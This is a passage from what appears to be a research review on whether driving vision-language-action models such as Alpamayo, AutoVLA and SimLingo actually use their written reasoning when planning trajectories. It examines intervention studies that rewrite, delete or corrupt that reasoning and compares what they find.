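The lane problem considerably weakens the Alpamayo result, but it doesn't show that the paths follow the text. We would expect agreement close to half if bends and headings outweighed most of the nudges, but also if the planner ignored the stated direction. A planner that always followed its text should score at least somewhat above half, because a lasting nudge on a truly straight road should still register correctly. The obvious next step would be to measure the same trajectories from the centre of the lane. Lane-relative positions made a difference for Yu and colleagues, whose automated monitors stopped raising false alarms on 21 pairs when they received them.

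Mayumu and colleagues, at the opposite extreme, score Alpamayo-R1's nudges as 100% consistent. They give explicit conditions only for stopping, decelerating and turning, so the nudges may have passed because no condition applied to them. The 74% from human annotators, who could see the road, is a more credible guide to Alpamayo's consistency than either of these results, although it covers all manoeuvres and a newer model.

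### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene. If a model wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck, they erased the truck from the camera images, kept the car's recorded motion and instructions the same, and ran the model again to get a new text and a new path.

To make the edits convincing, Manalu and colleagues located the object in every relevant frame, corrected the outlines by hand, and used an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the glow of a tail light after the vehicle had been removed. The edited images covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

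In the evaluated scenes, none of the new texts treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that the models were not simply inventing the objects they cited. This result is compatible with the many grounding failures in *Drive the Thoughts*, because detecting that a truck is gone is easier than determining which lane a vehicle is in or whether a gap is large enough.

The planned trajectory did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it should nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it should nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

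Both paths in this example start from the same position on the same road, so any bend affects them equally and cannot explain the failure. If the model follows both texts, the second path should lie to the left of the first. This comparison is therefore more convincing than the count of left and right endpoints, but Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such failures occur.

The recorded motion might explain why the path did not change. If the human driver had already begun moving right to avoid the truck, the car's recent positions would show that movement even with the truck gone from the images. A planner that relied on those positions would continue to the right regardless of the new text.

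### ORION's high alignment scores

The ranking of the models looks different for speed. In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues compared ORION with Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used three language models to label each text as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, then compared the labels with the speed the controller derived from the planned trajectory. Since a phrase like "maintain speed" can mean different things at different speeds, they allowed more than one label for both the text and the speed, and counted any overlap as a match.

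The table shows the percentage of matches when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the pedestrian, vehicle, light or sign.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 82 | 100 | 99 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 | 59 | 56 |
| Stopped car in the same lane | 92 | 64 | 13 |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 | 50 | 82 |
| Red light | 83 | 84 | 67 |
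| Green light | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Stop sign | 74 | 92 | 100 |

ORION looks best overall, with scores between 74% and 100% at every distance, but Alpamayo-R1 does better in four of these seven scenes, by a little in some and clearly in others. Both Alpamayo models do badly when a pedestrian is crossing, and Alpamayo-R1's score falls to 40% at less than 10 metres.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Alpamayo failures largely to timing. The car brakes early and is already crawling well before it reaches the obstacle, while the model keeps writing that it should slow down. The text doesn't match the current plan, but this is less worrying than if the car sped up after the model wrote "slow down".

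The scoring may also be too coarse for Alpamayo. At 2 to 4 metres per second, its planned action counted as holding speed in all but one of 4,542 cases, regardless of the text. To count as clearly accelerating or braking, the target speed for the next step had to differ from the current speed by more than 10%. If that step is a tenth of a second, a car moving at 3 metres per second would have to accelerate or brake at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is fairly abrupt. ORION's target speed comes from a different controller, so the same threshold may be harder for one model to meet than the other.

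The setting also favours ORION, which was trained on data from CARLA. The Alpamayo models were trained on real driving, so the simulated images were unfamiliar to them.

Even with this advantage, ORION often described the scene incorrectly. Its text matched its speed better than the other models' texts matched theirs, but it was the least accurate about the scene. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts contained invented details, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. When it mentioned a nearby red light, it named the right colour only 54% of the time. In a manual check of 126 ORION outputs, 14.3% contradicted themselves.

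This combination makes sense if the text and the path have a shared cause. When a pedestrian appears, the same image features can make the language model more likely to write "slow down" and make the planner brake. The two outputs can then agree even if the words don't affect the planner, and even if other parts of the text are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues adopt this explanation for ORION, partly because of what happened when they rewrote its reasoning.

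### When fog changes both the text and the path

A shared cause could also explain a result that seems to favour faithfulness. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, using clean images and eight kinds of corruption: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The corrupted path deviated from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

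Those distances are easy to misread. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat each 64-waypoint path as one long list of coordinates and measure the deviation as

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

where dᵢ is the distance between the two paths at waypoint i. If every waypoint shifts by 1 metre, the result is 8 metres. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres per waypoint, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The ratio of 5.3 is unaffected, but the paper's threshold for an unsafe deviation, 5 metres, amounts to only about 0.6 metres per waypoint. That is much less than the departure across several lanes that the paper associates with it.

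The test for a changed text is also strict, since a single different word counts. This seems to matter little, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed texts involved a different action word or a different reference to an object. In a typical case, the model first wrote that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, and then that it was keeping its lane because nothing needed attention.

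That example also shows how the correlation could arise without the planner using the text. A planner that receives only the images could produce it. If the planner could still detect the vehicle ahead through the fog, the text would stay the same and the path would shift by half a metre. If the fog hid the vehicle, the language model would write that the road is clear, and the planner, which couldn't detect the vehicle either, would speed up and shift the path by 2.7 metres. The path would then shift more than five times as far when the text changed, even though deleting the text would make no difference.

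Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this possibility. They call the relationship correlational and note that the language and the trajectory may share earlier representations without one determining the other. Across the eight kinds of corruption, the correlation between changed texts and path deviation is 0.99, but more severe damage to the images would affect both. For individual scenes, the correlation is 0.53.

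Random numbers might add to the effect. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run so that differences would come from the images. But the model also uses random numbers to choose its words. If the action expert's starting numbers come from the same sequence, a text of a different length would change them, and that alone could change the path.

Darkening the images often changed the planned path, but on average the new paths were about as far from the human driver's path as before. The path moved by more than Priyadershi and Frtunikj's 5-metre threshold in 51.7% of these scenes, while the average error against the human's path rose by only 0.05 metres. Darkening also changed 39% of the texts, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this and the small rise in error as a sign that the reasoning shifted while the path stayed nearly the same. But that error compares the model's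 path with the human's, not with the path the model planned before the image was darkened.

Such a correlation can still be useful as a warning. In these tests, changes in the text flagged 64.7% of the deviations above the threshold, with false alarms in 10.2% of the remaining cases. This is not yet a working alarm, however, because a car on the road would have no clean image to compare with.

Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera images, and labeled the response "faithful" whenever both the text and the path changed, which happened in 83.4% of cases. A response would get the same label if the altered images changed the text and the path independently. The text was also unstable to begin with, since changing only the random seed produced a different explanation in 88 of their 100 clips.

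If damaged images cause most of the joint changes in reasoning and path, the two should change together less when the images stay intact. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted only the text prompts of two Alpamayo models and found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and in the path. This fits the idea that damaged images change both, but the correlation may also be weak because a garbled prompt alters the reasoning in ways that matter little to how the car should drive.

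## Does a model plan worse without its reasoning?

Damaged images can change both the reasoning and the path, so a better experiment changes only the reasoning, most simply by removing it. If a model plans just as well without reasoning, the reasoning isn't necessary for good planning, though a model that does write it might still use it.

### Training models with and without reasoning

Song and colleagues built a dataset called DriveMind for this purpose. It contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real-world driving recordings released by the company Motional. About a third come from hard scenes, such as turns and crossings with pedestrians. Each sample stores the camera images, the driving priors (written out as text), the reasoning and the next three seconds of the path separately, so they could leave out any of the first three and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same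 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. They tested the resulting models on 14 types of scene, with 200 scenes of each type.

The table shows their scores out of 100 for three-second plans, along with the average displacement error in metres.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and priors | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| Images and priors, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
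| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning and images, no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning and images, no past motion or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
| Reasoning and images, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

Training models to reason before planning made almost no difference to their scores, and neither did letting them see the road. The same was true in the hard scenes, where the blind model scored 91.53 in open-loop testing and the full model scored 91.31. The only sign of a benefit from reasoning was a lower collision rate, 2.15% compared with 2.55% without it. That difference is about 11 scenes in 2,800 and could easily be due to chance.

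Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis to explain these results. Under this hypothesis, current training produces planners that rely mainly on the priors, and the reasoning is a by-product that doesn't cause the plan.

### How a blind model can score well

An example from DriveMind shows how much the priors reveal. A car is driving slowly around what looks like a hotel drop-off loop, at 3.71 metres per second. Over the past three seconds, its sideways velocity has changed from 1.27 metres per second to the right to only 0.10, an average change of 0.39 metres per second every second. If the forward speed stays the same and the sideways trend continues, then three seconds later the car will be

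3.71 × 3 = 11.1 metres ahead, and

−0.10 × 3 + ½ × 0.39 × 3² = 1.5 metres to the left.

The human driver ended up 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left, about 1.4 metres from this forecast. Most of the error comes from the driver slowing down. A trained model could have predicted the slowdown too, because the priors include the lane's speed limit of 3.24 metres per second.

The scoring is also lenient. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if it strays more than 6 metres from the human path, and a scene fails on this measure only if more than 30% of its plans miss. If the driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared and the model continues at a constant speed, the model will be 4.5 metres off after three seconds, which doesn't count as a miss. The closed-loop score includes collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed and comfort, but has no component for running a red light,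 so a blind model could run one without losing points for the violation itself.

Lenient scoring doesn't explain the whole result, since the average errors in metres were also nearly identical. The more likely explanation is that planning three seconds ahead doesn't require reasoning in many of these scenes. In a scene labeled "changing lane", for example, the car's recent motion may already show which way it is going.

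The collapse without priors, which Song and colleagues also treat as evidence for their hypothesis, is less convincing. The images all show the same moment, so they don't reveal how fast the car is moving. A model that overestimates the speed by 2 metres per second will put its last waypoint 6 metres too far ahead, even if it has understood the scene perfectly. The collapse shows that planning requires the car's speed, which a faithful planner would need too.

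### What one trained model relies on

The comparison between the first two rows has a different limitation, because they describe two separately trained models. The model that learned to reason might depend on its text even if the model that never did may have found another way to the same plan. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change something in that model or its input.

Song and colleagues did this for the images. They gave the full model pictures from a contradictory scene and kept the correct priors. Its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.36, and its closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.27. The model presumably also wrote its reasoning about the wrong scene, which evidently did little harm to the plan. (They replaced the stated decision directly as well, with similarly small effects.)

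Song and colleagues then measured attention in a version of the model trained with an additional RL stage. While this model was generating its path, 27% of the attention in its final layer went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. About half went to the rest of the text. They read this as a sign that the reasoning and the plan are almost entirely disconnected.

The attention figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The reasoning received more attention than the priors in both the middle layer (21% against 18%) and the shallow layer (17% against 12%). We would also expect a faithful planner to give the images little attention, since it would get its information about the scene from the text. The images received up to 12% of the model's attention while it was writing its reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

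More generally, attention weights don't show how much each input affects the output. A small weight on a large value vector can have more effect than a large weight on a small one, and later layers can cancel or fail to use the information that attention brings in.

### Changing the stated velocity

The most informative of these experiments changes the priors. Song and colleagues add a false sideways velocity to the model's text input, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed, and leave the images alone. They then measure how far the end of the path moves, relative to how far the car would drift at that sideways velocity:

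RID = average of ‖pᵢ − p̃ᵢ‖ / (δ · vᵢ · T),

where pᵢ and p̃ᵢ are the endpoints before and after the change, vᵢ is the speed and T is the length of the plan. RID stands for relative intervention degree. For a car travelling at 12 metres per second, δ = 0.1 means a false drift of 1.2 metres per second, or 3.6 metres over three seconds. If the endpoint also moves by 3.6 metres, the RID is 1.

At δ = 0.1, the endpoints moved by an average of 5.89 metres over 300 scenes, and the RID was 2.17. They therefore moved more than twice as far as the false velocity implied, and farther than the width of a typical lane. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that Song and colleagues did not train for driving, had an RID of 1.35.

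A car in normal driving hardly slides sideways, so a sideways drift of a tenth of its speed is an unusual input, which may explain part of this overreaction. But a change of only 2% still had an RID of 1.00, so even a small error passed fully into the plan. A planner may reasonably rely on its stated velocity when the images can't show it. But faithfulness depends on whether the written decision constrains the path, and in one straight-road example the text remained correct while the path veered far to the side.

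In a second version of the probe, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned direction also reversed. In every output they inspected by hand, the written reasoning still supported the correct manoeuvre, but the planned path followed the false history.

The decoupling hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for these models when the priors and the text disagree about direction, since the priors override the text. It is harder to tell whether the text contributes when they agree, as they normally do. The experiments also cover only three-second plans, and the benefits of reasoning might appear only in longer ones.

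### Where training on reasoning helps

NVIDIA did find a benefit from reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* compares two half-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason before planning and one trained only to produce trajectories. On difficult scenes, reasoning cut the average error of the closest of six paths from 0.994 to 0.868 metres (more than 12%). On more ordinary scenes, the error fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres (about 5%).

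Those figures are for plans of about six seconds. Over the first three seconds, the error fell only from 0.315 to 0.290 metres on difficult scenes and from 0.262 to 0.254 on ordinary ones. The 8-millimetre gain on ordinary scenes is close to Song and colleagues' finding of no gain. A smaller gain over three seconds makes sense, because the error from missing a change in acceleration grows with the square of time. The constant-speed forecast that was 4.5 metres off after three seconds of braking would be 18 metres off after six, so the decision to brake matters much more in the longer plan.

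Much of the gain may not require full sentences. A third model, which wrote only short labels for the manoeuvre before its trajectory, achieved about half of the improvement, with an error of 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes.

NVIDIA also reports that reasoning reduced the rate of leaving the road by 35% and the rate of close encounters by 25% in closed-loop simulation, but the test used only 75 scenes. The off-road rate fell from 17% to 11%, with error margins of 3 and 2 points, which is reasonably encouraging. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene.

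This gain again comes from comparing separately trained models, so it doesn't show that Alpamayo-R1 uses its text at run time. Training on the text may instead have improved the internal representations that the planner uses. If so, the model would plan equally well with its reasoning switched off. A simple check would be to run the finished model with and without its reasoning.

### Models that reason selectively

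Some developers train a single model to reason in some scenes and plan immediately in others. In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples with and without reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model produced several answers for each scene, some with reasoning and some without. The reward favoured one type of answer based on which scored better on average and whether the scene was initially labelled simple or challenging.

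They tested it on NAVSIM, which uses recorded real driving to score four-second plans on collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. NAVSIM is a better test of whether reasoning helps because planning from the car's own state alone works much less well there. A small network given only that state scored 65.6 out of 100.

| Training | Never reasons | Always reasons | Chooses |
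|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.3 | 86.2 | – |
| SFT and RL | 88.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

Reasoning added 2.9 points after SFT but only 0.6 after RL. It seems that RL without reasoning could also teach the model most of what it gained from reasoning. The adaptive model, which chooses when to reason, did best. It reasoned in 96% of the challenging scenes and skipped reasoning in 84% of the simple ones.

In simple scenes, most of the adaptive model's gain probably came from how Luo and colleagues trained it rather than from the reasoning it wrote. It scored 90.7 in these scenes, compared with 88.5 for the model that never reasons, but it reasoned in only 16% of them. If that 16% accounted for the whole 2.2-point gain, the adaptive model would have to score almost 14 points higher there on average, which is hard to believe when the baseline is already 88.5.

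Other results on the same benchmark also make written reasoning look optional. Zhou and colleagues' AutoVLA, which can plan with or without reasoning, scores 89.1 in a comparison by *AutoVLA-D* (2026). AutoVLA-D, which comes from a different group, scores 92.0, but it drafts a coarse path before it writes its reasoning and then produces the final path. The reasoning can influence only the revision, and it may simply justify the draft. *NoRD* (2026) leaves out reasoning and still reports strong driving performance, though it does not claim that reasoning can't help.

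### Switching the language off in one model

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, ran the comparison that the separately trained models leave out. They used SimLingo, a driving VLA that normally writes language before its path but can also produce the path directly. They drove it repeatedly through 220 simulated routes in both modes, with the same weights, and used statistical tests to sort the routes:

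| Effect of the language on driving | Share of routes | Number of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 14.5% | 32 |
| No clear effect | 61.8% | 136 |
| Harmed | 23.6% | 52 |

Overall, SimLingo completed 66.91% of routes successfully with language at nearly every step and 69.55% without any. The difference is small, but the language helped in some cases and hurt in others, and both effects are equally good evidence that it influences the driving. The average scores in DriveMind could also combine opposite effects.

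Some routes will end up in the wrong group by chance, but chance can't explain the overall pattern. Ling and colleagues used about 400 other routes to train a small network to predict from SimLingo's internal state when language would help. When this network switched language on for 21% of the time, the success rate rose to 76.18%. Switching it on at random for a similar share of the time gave 70.01%.

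The complexity of the scene did not predict when language helped, which seems to conflict with AdaThinkDrive. A rule that turned language on for complex routes reached at most 71.40%. The predictor trained on SimLingo also failed to improve another driving model's success rate. So whether reasoning helps seems to depend on what the model can already do without it, and not only on how hard the scene would look to a person.

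This is the best evidence so far that generated language can change how a driving model drives, but it doesn't establish that the car did what the words said. Switching the language off removes both the words and the extra computation the model performs while writing them, and either could account for the difference.

### When the text has to do the work

Performance tests can show that a model depends on its written reasoning when it can't do the task any other way. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before producing output. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Xin's box-swapping task required this kind of calculation, so the models failed at it without their written steps.

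If a model's layers can plan the trajectory without written reasoning, the model may or may not learn to use its text, and it can score well either way. Routine driving is usually like this. Staying in a lane for three seconds mostly requires the current speed and the curve of the road, and following another car requires its distance and relative speed. A network can compute a path from those quantities without writing anything.

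An all-way stop is a more promising case, because the car has to work out which vehicles arrived first and wait for each in turn. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example in which the model correctly reasons that it should yield to two vehicles. But a large enough network might be able to work this out within its layers, so researchers would have to show that the same model fails without its text. The 32 routes on which SimLingo drives worse when it writes nothing are a good place to start.

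Developers could also make the reasoning necessary by blocking the other ways information reaches the planner. *LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) does a version of this with vectors in place of words. In the first stage of training, the path tokens cannot attend to the images, so information about the scene has to pass through the reasoning vectors. The planner still receives the car's speed and past motion and can extrapolate from them. In the second stage, the planner regains access to the images because it needs their fine detail, so the reasoning no longer has to carry the information about the scene.

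## Does the trajectory change when the reasoning is rewritten?

Switching off SimLingo's language removed both the words and the computation behind them. Rewriting the words separates the two. If a model has written that it will stop for a pedestrian, researchers can replace that sentence with one about a clear road, keep the images the same, and check whether the planned path gets longer.

Results from rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning seem to conflict. Two groups found that new text shifts the model's planned path, while another found no effect, even with the camera images hidden. The groups used different methods to insert the text and measure the paths, which explains a good part of the disagreement.

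### Changing only the words

Manalu and colleagues run the test in five steps:

1. Run the model normally on a recorded scene and save the reasoning it writes.
2. Feed that reasoning back in, unedited, and decode the path. This path is the baseline.
3. Feed in an edited version with the same images, past motion, instructions and random seed, and decode the path again.
4. Measure how far the new path lies from the baseline.
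5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and subtract the distance it causes.

The second step is there because the act of inserting text could itself disturb the model. The baseline and the edited path both go through the same insertion, so the comparison should not mistake that disturbance for an effect of the words. The paraphrase deals with a different problem, which is that a network may react to any change in wording. For an edit T in scene s, the formula is

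Δ_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s)) − D(a_para(s), a_self(s)),

where a_self is the baseline path, a_T is the path after the edit, a_para is the path after the paraphrase, and D is a distance such as ADE. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect counts as 0.6 metres.

This subtraction can understate the effect of meaning. Suppose the new wording moves a waypoint 0.3 metres sideways and the new meaning moves it 0.4 metres forward. The waypoint moves √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres in total, so subtracting the 0.3 metres due to wording leaves 0.2 metres, half of what the meaning contributed. The subtraction can also overstate the effect of meaning if the edited sentence is worded more strangely than the paraphrase.

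Manalu and colleagues use five kinds of edit:

| Edit | What replaces the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | The explanation becomes an empty string |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | The explanation becomes a column of dots |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left around a truck on the right becomes nudging right around a truck on the left |
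| Negate | A fixed template that contradicts the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the path is clear |
| Swap | A decision sentence from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |

The language model Llama 3.1 writes the paraphrases and the mistakes. Qwen3.5, a model from a different family, labels the speed and steering decisions in each text. Manalu and colleagues use these labels to check that the mistakes and negations call for a different manoeuvre.

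### Two models with opposite weaknesses

They tested AutoVLA on 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to the real driving recordings of the nuScenes dataset. They also tested AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, a collection of real driving in the format that the Alpamayo models normally receive. The table gives the average displacement in metres, after subtracting the paraphrase effect from the five edits. The last row gives the displacement when the cameras were blank.

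| Change | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.450 | 0.667 | 0.005 |
| Filler | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.098 |
| Swap | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.475 |
| Mistake | 0.196 | 0.261 | 0.639 |
| Negate | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.37 | 2.58 | 3.28 |

For Alpamayo 1.5, a reversed decision (the "mistake" edit) moves the path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase does. Blanking the cameras moves it by 3.28 metres, so the text effect is

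0.639 / 3.28 = 19.5%

of the camera effect. This doesn't mean that the text determines a fifth of the path. Blank images are an extreme input, and a model that relied less on its cameras would have a higher percentage without relying any more on its text.

By the end of the 6.4-second plan, reversing the decision in the reasoning moves the path by 2.09 metres more than paraphrasing it does. Extra braking of only 0.1 metres per second squared would have about the same effect, since ½ × 0.1 × 6.4² = 2.05. A car stopping for something might brake at 2 metres per second squared, twenty times as hard.

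However, the average could hide a few large responses. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second switched from keeping its speed to braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would finish 39 metres short of its baseline, and its ADE would be almost 14 metres. A model that fully followed the rewritten reasoning in one scene out of twenty, and didn't change its path in the other nineteen, would therefore produce roughly the average that Manalu and colleagues found. ADE also doesn't measure direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as an effect too.

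The best evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning is that three different edits had similar effects. A fluent reversal, a stiff template and a sentence borrowed from another scene each moved the path 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. A column of dots moved it only 0.098 metres more than a paraphrase. If the model were reacting only to odd wording, the dots should have moved the path at least as much as the normal sentence from another scene.

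Deleting the text changed the trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 can plan close to its usual path without the text, presumably because the images and recent motion already imply that path. A sentence that calls for a different path can still change the trajectory, and an experiment that only removes the reasoning would miss this effect.

AutoVLA shows nearly the opposite pattern. On both datasets, its path moved most when the reasoning was deleted or replaced with dots. Substituting a decision from another scene hardly moved the path, and on DriveLM it had less than a thirtieth of the effect of deleting the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues conclude that AutoVLA's path depends more on the presence or form of the text than on the decision it contains.

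The test may exaggerate this contrast. AutoVLA was trained to write either full reasoning or a fixed phrase stating that none is needed, so an empty space or a column of dots probably never appeared in its place during training. Inserting the fixed phrase would be a fairer way to remove the reasoning. The edits also replace Alpamayo's whole one-sentence explanation but only the block of AutoVLA's reasoning that justifies the action, and the rest of that reasoning may still imply the original decision.

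Even with these reservations, the results illustrate why agreement between text and path is weak evidence that the text explains the path. AutoVLA's path nearly always ended on the side stated in its text, but most changes to the stated decision barely affected it. Alpamayo 1.5's path responded more to such changes, even though it matched the text far less often by that imperfect measure.

### Braking for obstacles that are not there

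Nguyen and colleagues measured the direction of the response as well as its size. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator on empty roads and replaced its reasoning with a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian, stopping for a stationary car, or accelerating because the road was clear.

They also checked the insertion more thoroughly by feeding the model's own text back in. In all seven runs of Alpamayo 1.5 that they logged for this check, the resulting KV cache was bit-for-bit identical to the original. With the random numbers fixed, the path was identical too, so any difference after they changed the sentence must have come from the new words.

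The table shows how each text changed the distance covered, in metres. The first two results columns compare single plans, frame by frame, over a two-second horizon. The last column comes from closed-loop driving, where the simulated car followed the altered plans.

| Inserted text | Two-second path, urban road | Two-second path, suburban road | Distance driven after 5.9 seconds, urban road |
|---|---|---|---|
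| The model's own | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.6 |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.2 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −14.9 |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −20.1 |

In the single plans, the braking texts shortened the path and the accelerating text lengthened it, on both roads. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a paraphrase or shuffled words on Alpamayo, but the opposite signs do a similar job. A general disturbance from unfamiliar wording might shorten every path, but it is unlikely to shorten or lengthen the path according to what the sentence calls for. (The same group found no such match between meaning and direction in ORION.)

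The single-plan effects are again small. On the urban road, the braking texts shortened the two-second path by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, equivalent to about 0.2 metres per second squared of extra braking. Taken literally, the inserted sentence meant the car should stop. A driver braking at 2 metres per second squared would cover 4 metres less in the same two seconds, about ten times the reduction the text produced.

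The effects were much larger in closed-loop driving. With the text about a stationary car inserted at every step, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than its baseline after 5.9 seconds, a difference of about a third of the route's length. Steady extra braking of about 1.2 metres per second squared would produce the same difference and leave the car almost 7 metres per second slower. The differences for the accelerating text and the model's own text were within the margin of error.

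The effect probably grows through feedback from the car's recent motion. In the single-plan test, the model's other inputs come from a car that is still driving normally, so they conflict with the inserted text. In closed loop, the first slightly slower plan slows the car, and the slowing appears in the recent positions the model receives for its next plan. The motion history then starts to match the text. A small effect on each plan can therefore greatly change where the car ends up, although the driving priors cause part of the final braking.

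Alpamayo 1.5 also got stuck on the suburban road when it wrote its own text, and it did not finish the route in any of the four trials. Its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the accelerating text instead, the model finished every time. In this case, the invented obstacles seem to have been a cause of the failure, so the text helped explain the model's behaviour even though it described the road incorrectly.

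### Text against visible obstacles

On an empty road, little in the images can conflict with a sentence about braking, so Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in the simulated road and supplied text that falsely described the road as clear. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car no longer braked for less visible pedestrians, but it still stopped when a stationary car occupied the lane. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the text can override what the cameras show only when the obstacle does not stand out enough.

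The contrast between the pedestrians and the stopped car is clear, but its cause is less certain because there were only four trials per condition. A pedestrian is smaller than a car, but it is also a different kind of object, which Alpamayo 1.5 may recognise less reliably in simulated images. In their own text, both Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo-R1 always mentioned a stopped car in their lane at medium range but missed a pedestrian there about a quarter of the time.

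The influence of the text depends on the scene. The same sentence may help determine the path on an empty road and have no effect behind a stopped car, so we can't judge from a single percentage for a model whether its explanation of a particular path is faithful. The text also seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak, which is when it is more likely to be wrong, because the language model writes it from the same images.

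Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off. If the text strongly affects the path, the explanation is more faithful, but errors in the text can cause dangerous driving. A planner that ignores the text is protected from those errors, but the text doesn't explain what the planner does.

### Studies that found little or no effect

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving VLA, on a scene where the car is accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: being cautious about a pedestrian near the crossing, braking hard for a red light, accelerating, turning left and turning right. They tried this with all inputs, with the images hidden, with the car's past motion hidden, and with both hidden. If the reasoning affected the planned trajectory, the five alternatives should have produced clearly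 different paths.

Rewriting the reasoning did not change either model's paths when the images were available. OpenREAD's paths began to change when the images were hidden, and changed much more when the past motion was hidden as well. As with visible obstacles, the text had more influence when there was less other evidence. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5's paths in any of these conditions, even with both the images and the past motion hidden.

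CausalDriveBench contains 7,285 questions and 1,000 alternative trajectories, but its rewriting test used one scene, and the results are visual judgments such as "no effect" and "some effect". The test is therefore much weaker evidence than the size of the benchmark might suggest. In its main text, CausalDriveBench appropriately calls the test an existence proof for a single scene, but in its appendix it draws the much broader conclusion that current driving VLAs produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory instead of before it.

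The benchmark's larger results are about a different question, whether models that answer questions about cause and effect more accurately also predict the trajectory more accurately. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found no correlation between the two, reporting −0.1 in the main text and about zero in the appendix. With only 13 models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5.

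The correlation compares different models, so it shows whether models that answer causal questions well also plan accurately. Even a precisely measured correlation of zero would not show that the models ignore their reasoning. One model could follow every decision it writes but place its waypoints imprecisely, and another could plan accurately from the car's speed but answer the questions badly. To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers have to change that reasoning and see if the trajectory changes.

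CausalDriveBench also asked models to plan under an altered premise, for example that a pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same as its normal path in 34% of these cases, and changed meaningfully in the appropriate direction in 16.8%. That is a poor result, but it seems inconsistent with the appendix's claim that the premise enters through the same inert channel as the reasoning, since an inert channel should have left the path the same nearly every time. Some of the changes may have other causes, because most of these questions asked for a path over a different time span than the normal one.

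Song and colleagues also replaced the written decisions of a trained model. The model's planning scores were then 92.39 and 92.17 out of 100, within half a point of its score with its own text. They treat this as support for their view that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues, however, say the study does not test what happens when the meaning of a fixed model's reasoning is changed. They cite a 2025 preprint of the paper, which has since been revised, so they may have read a version without these results.

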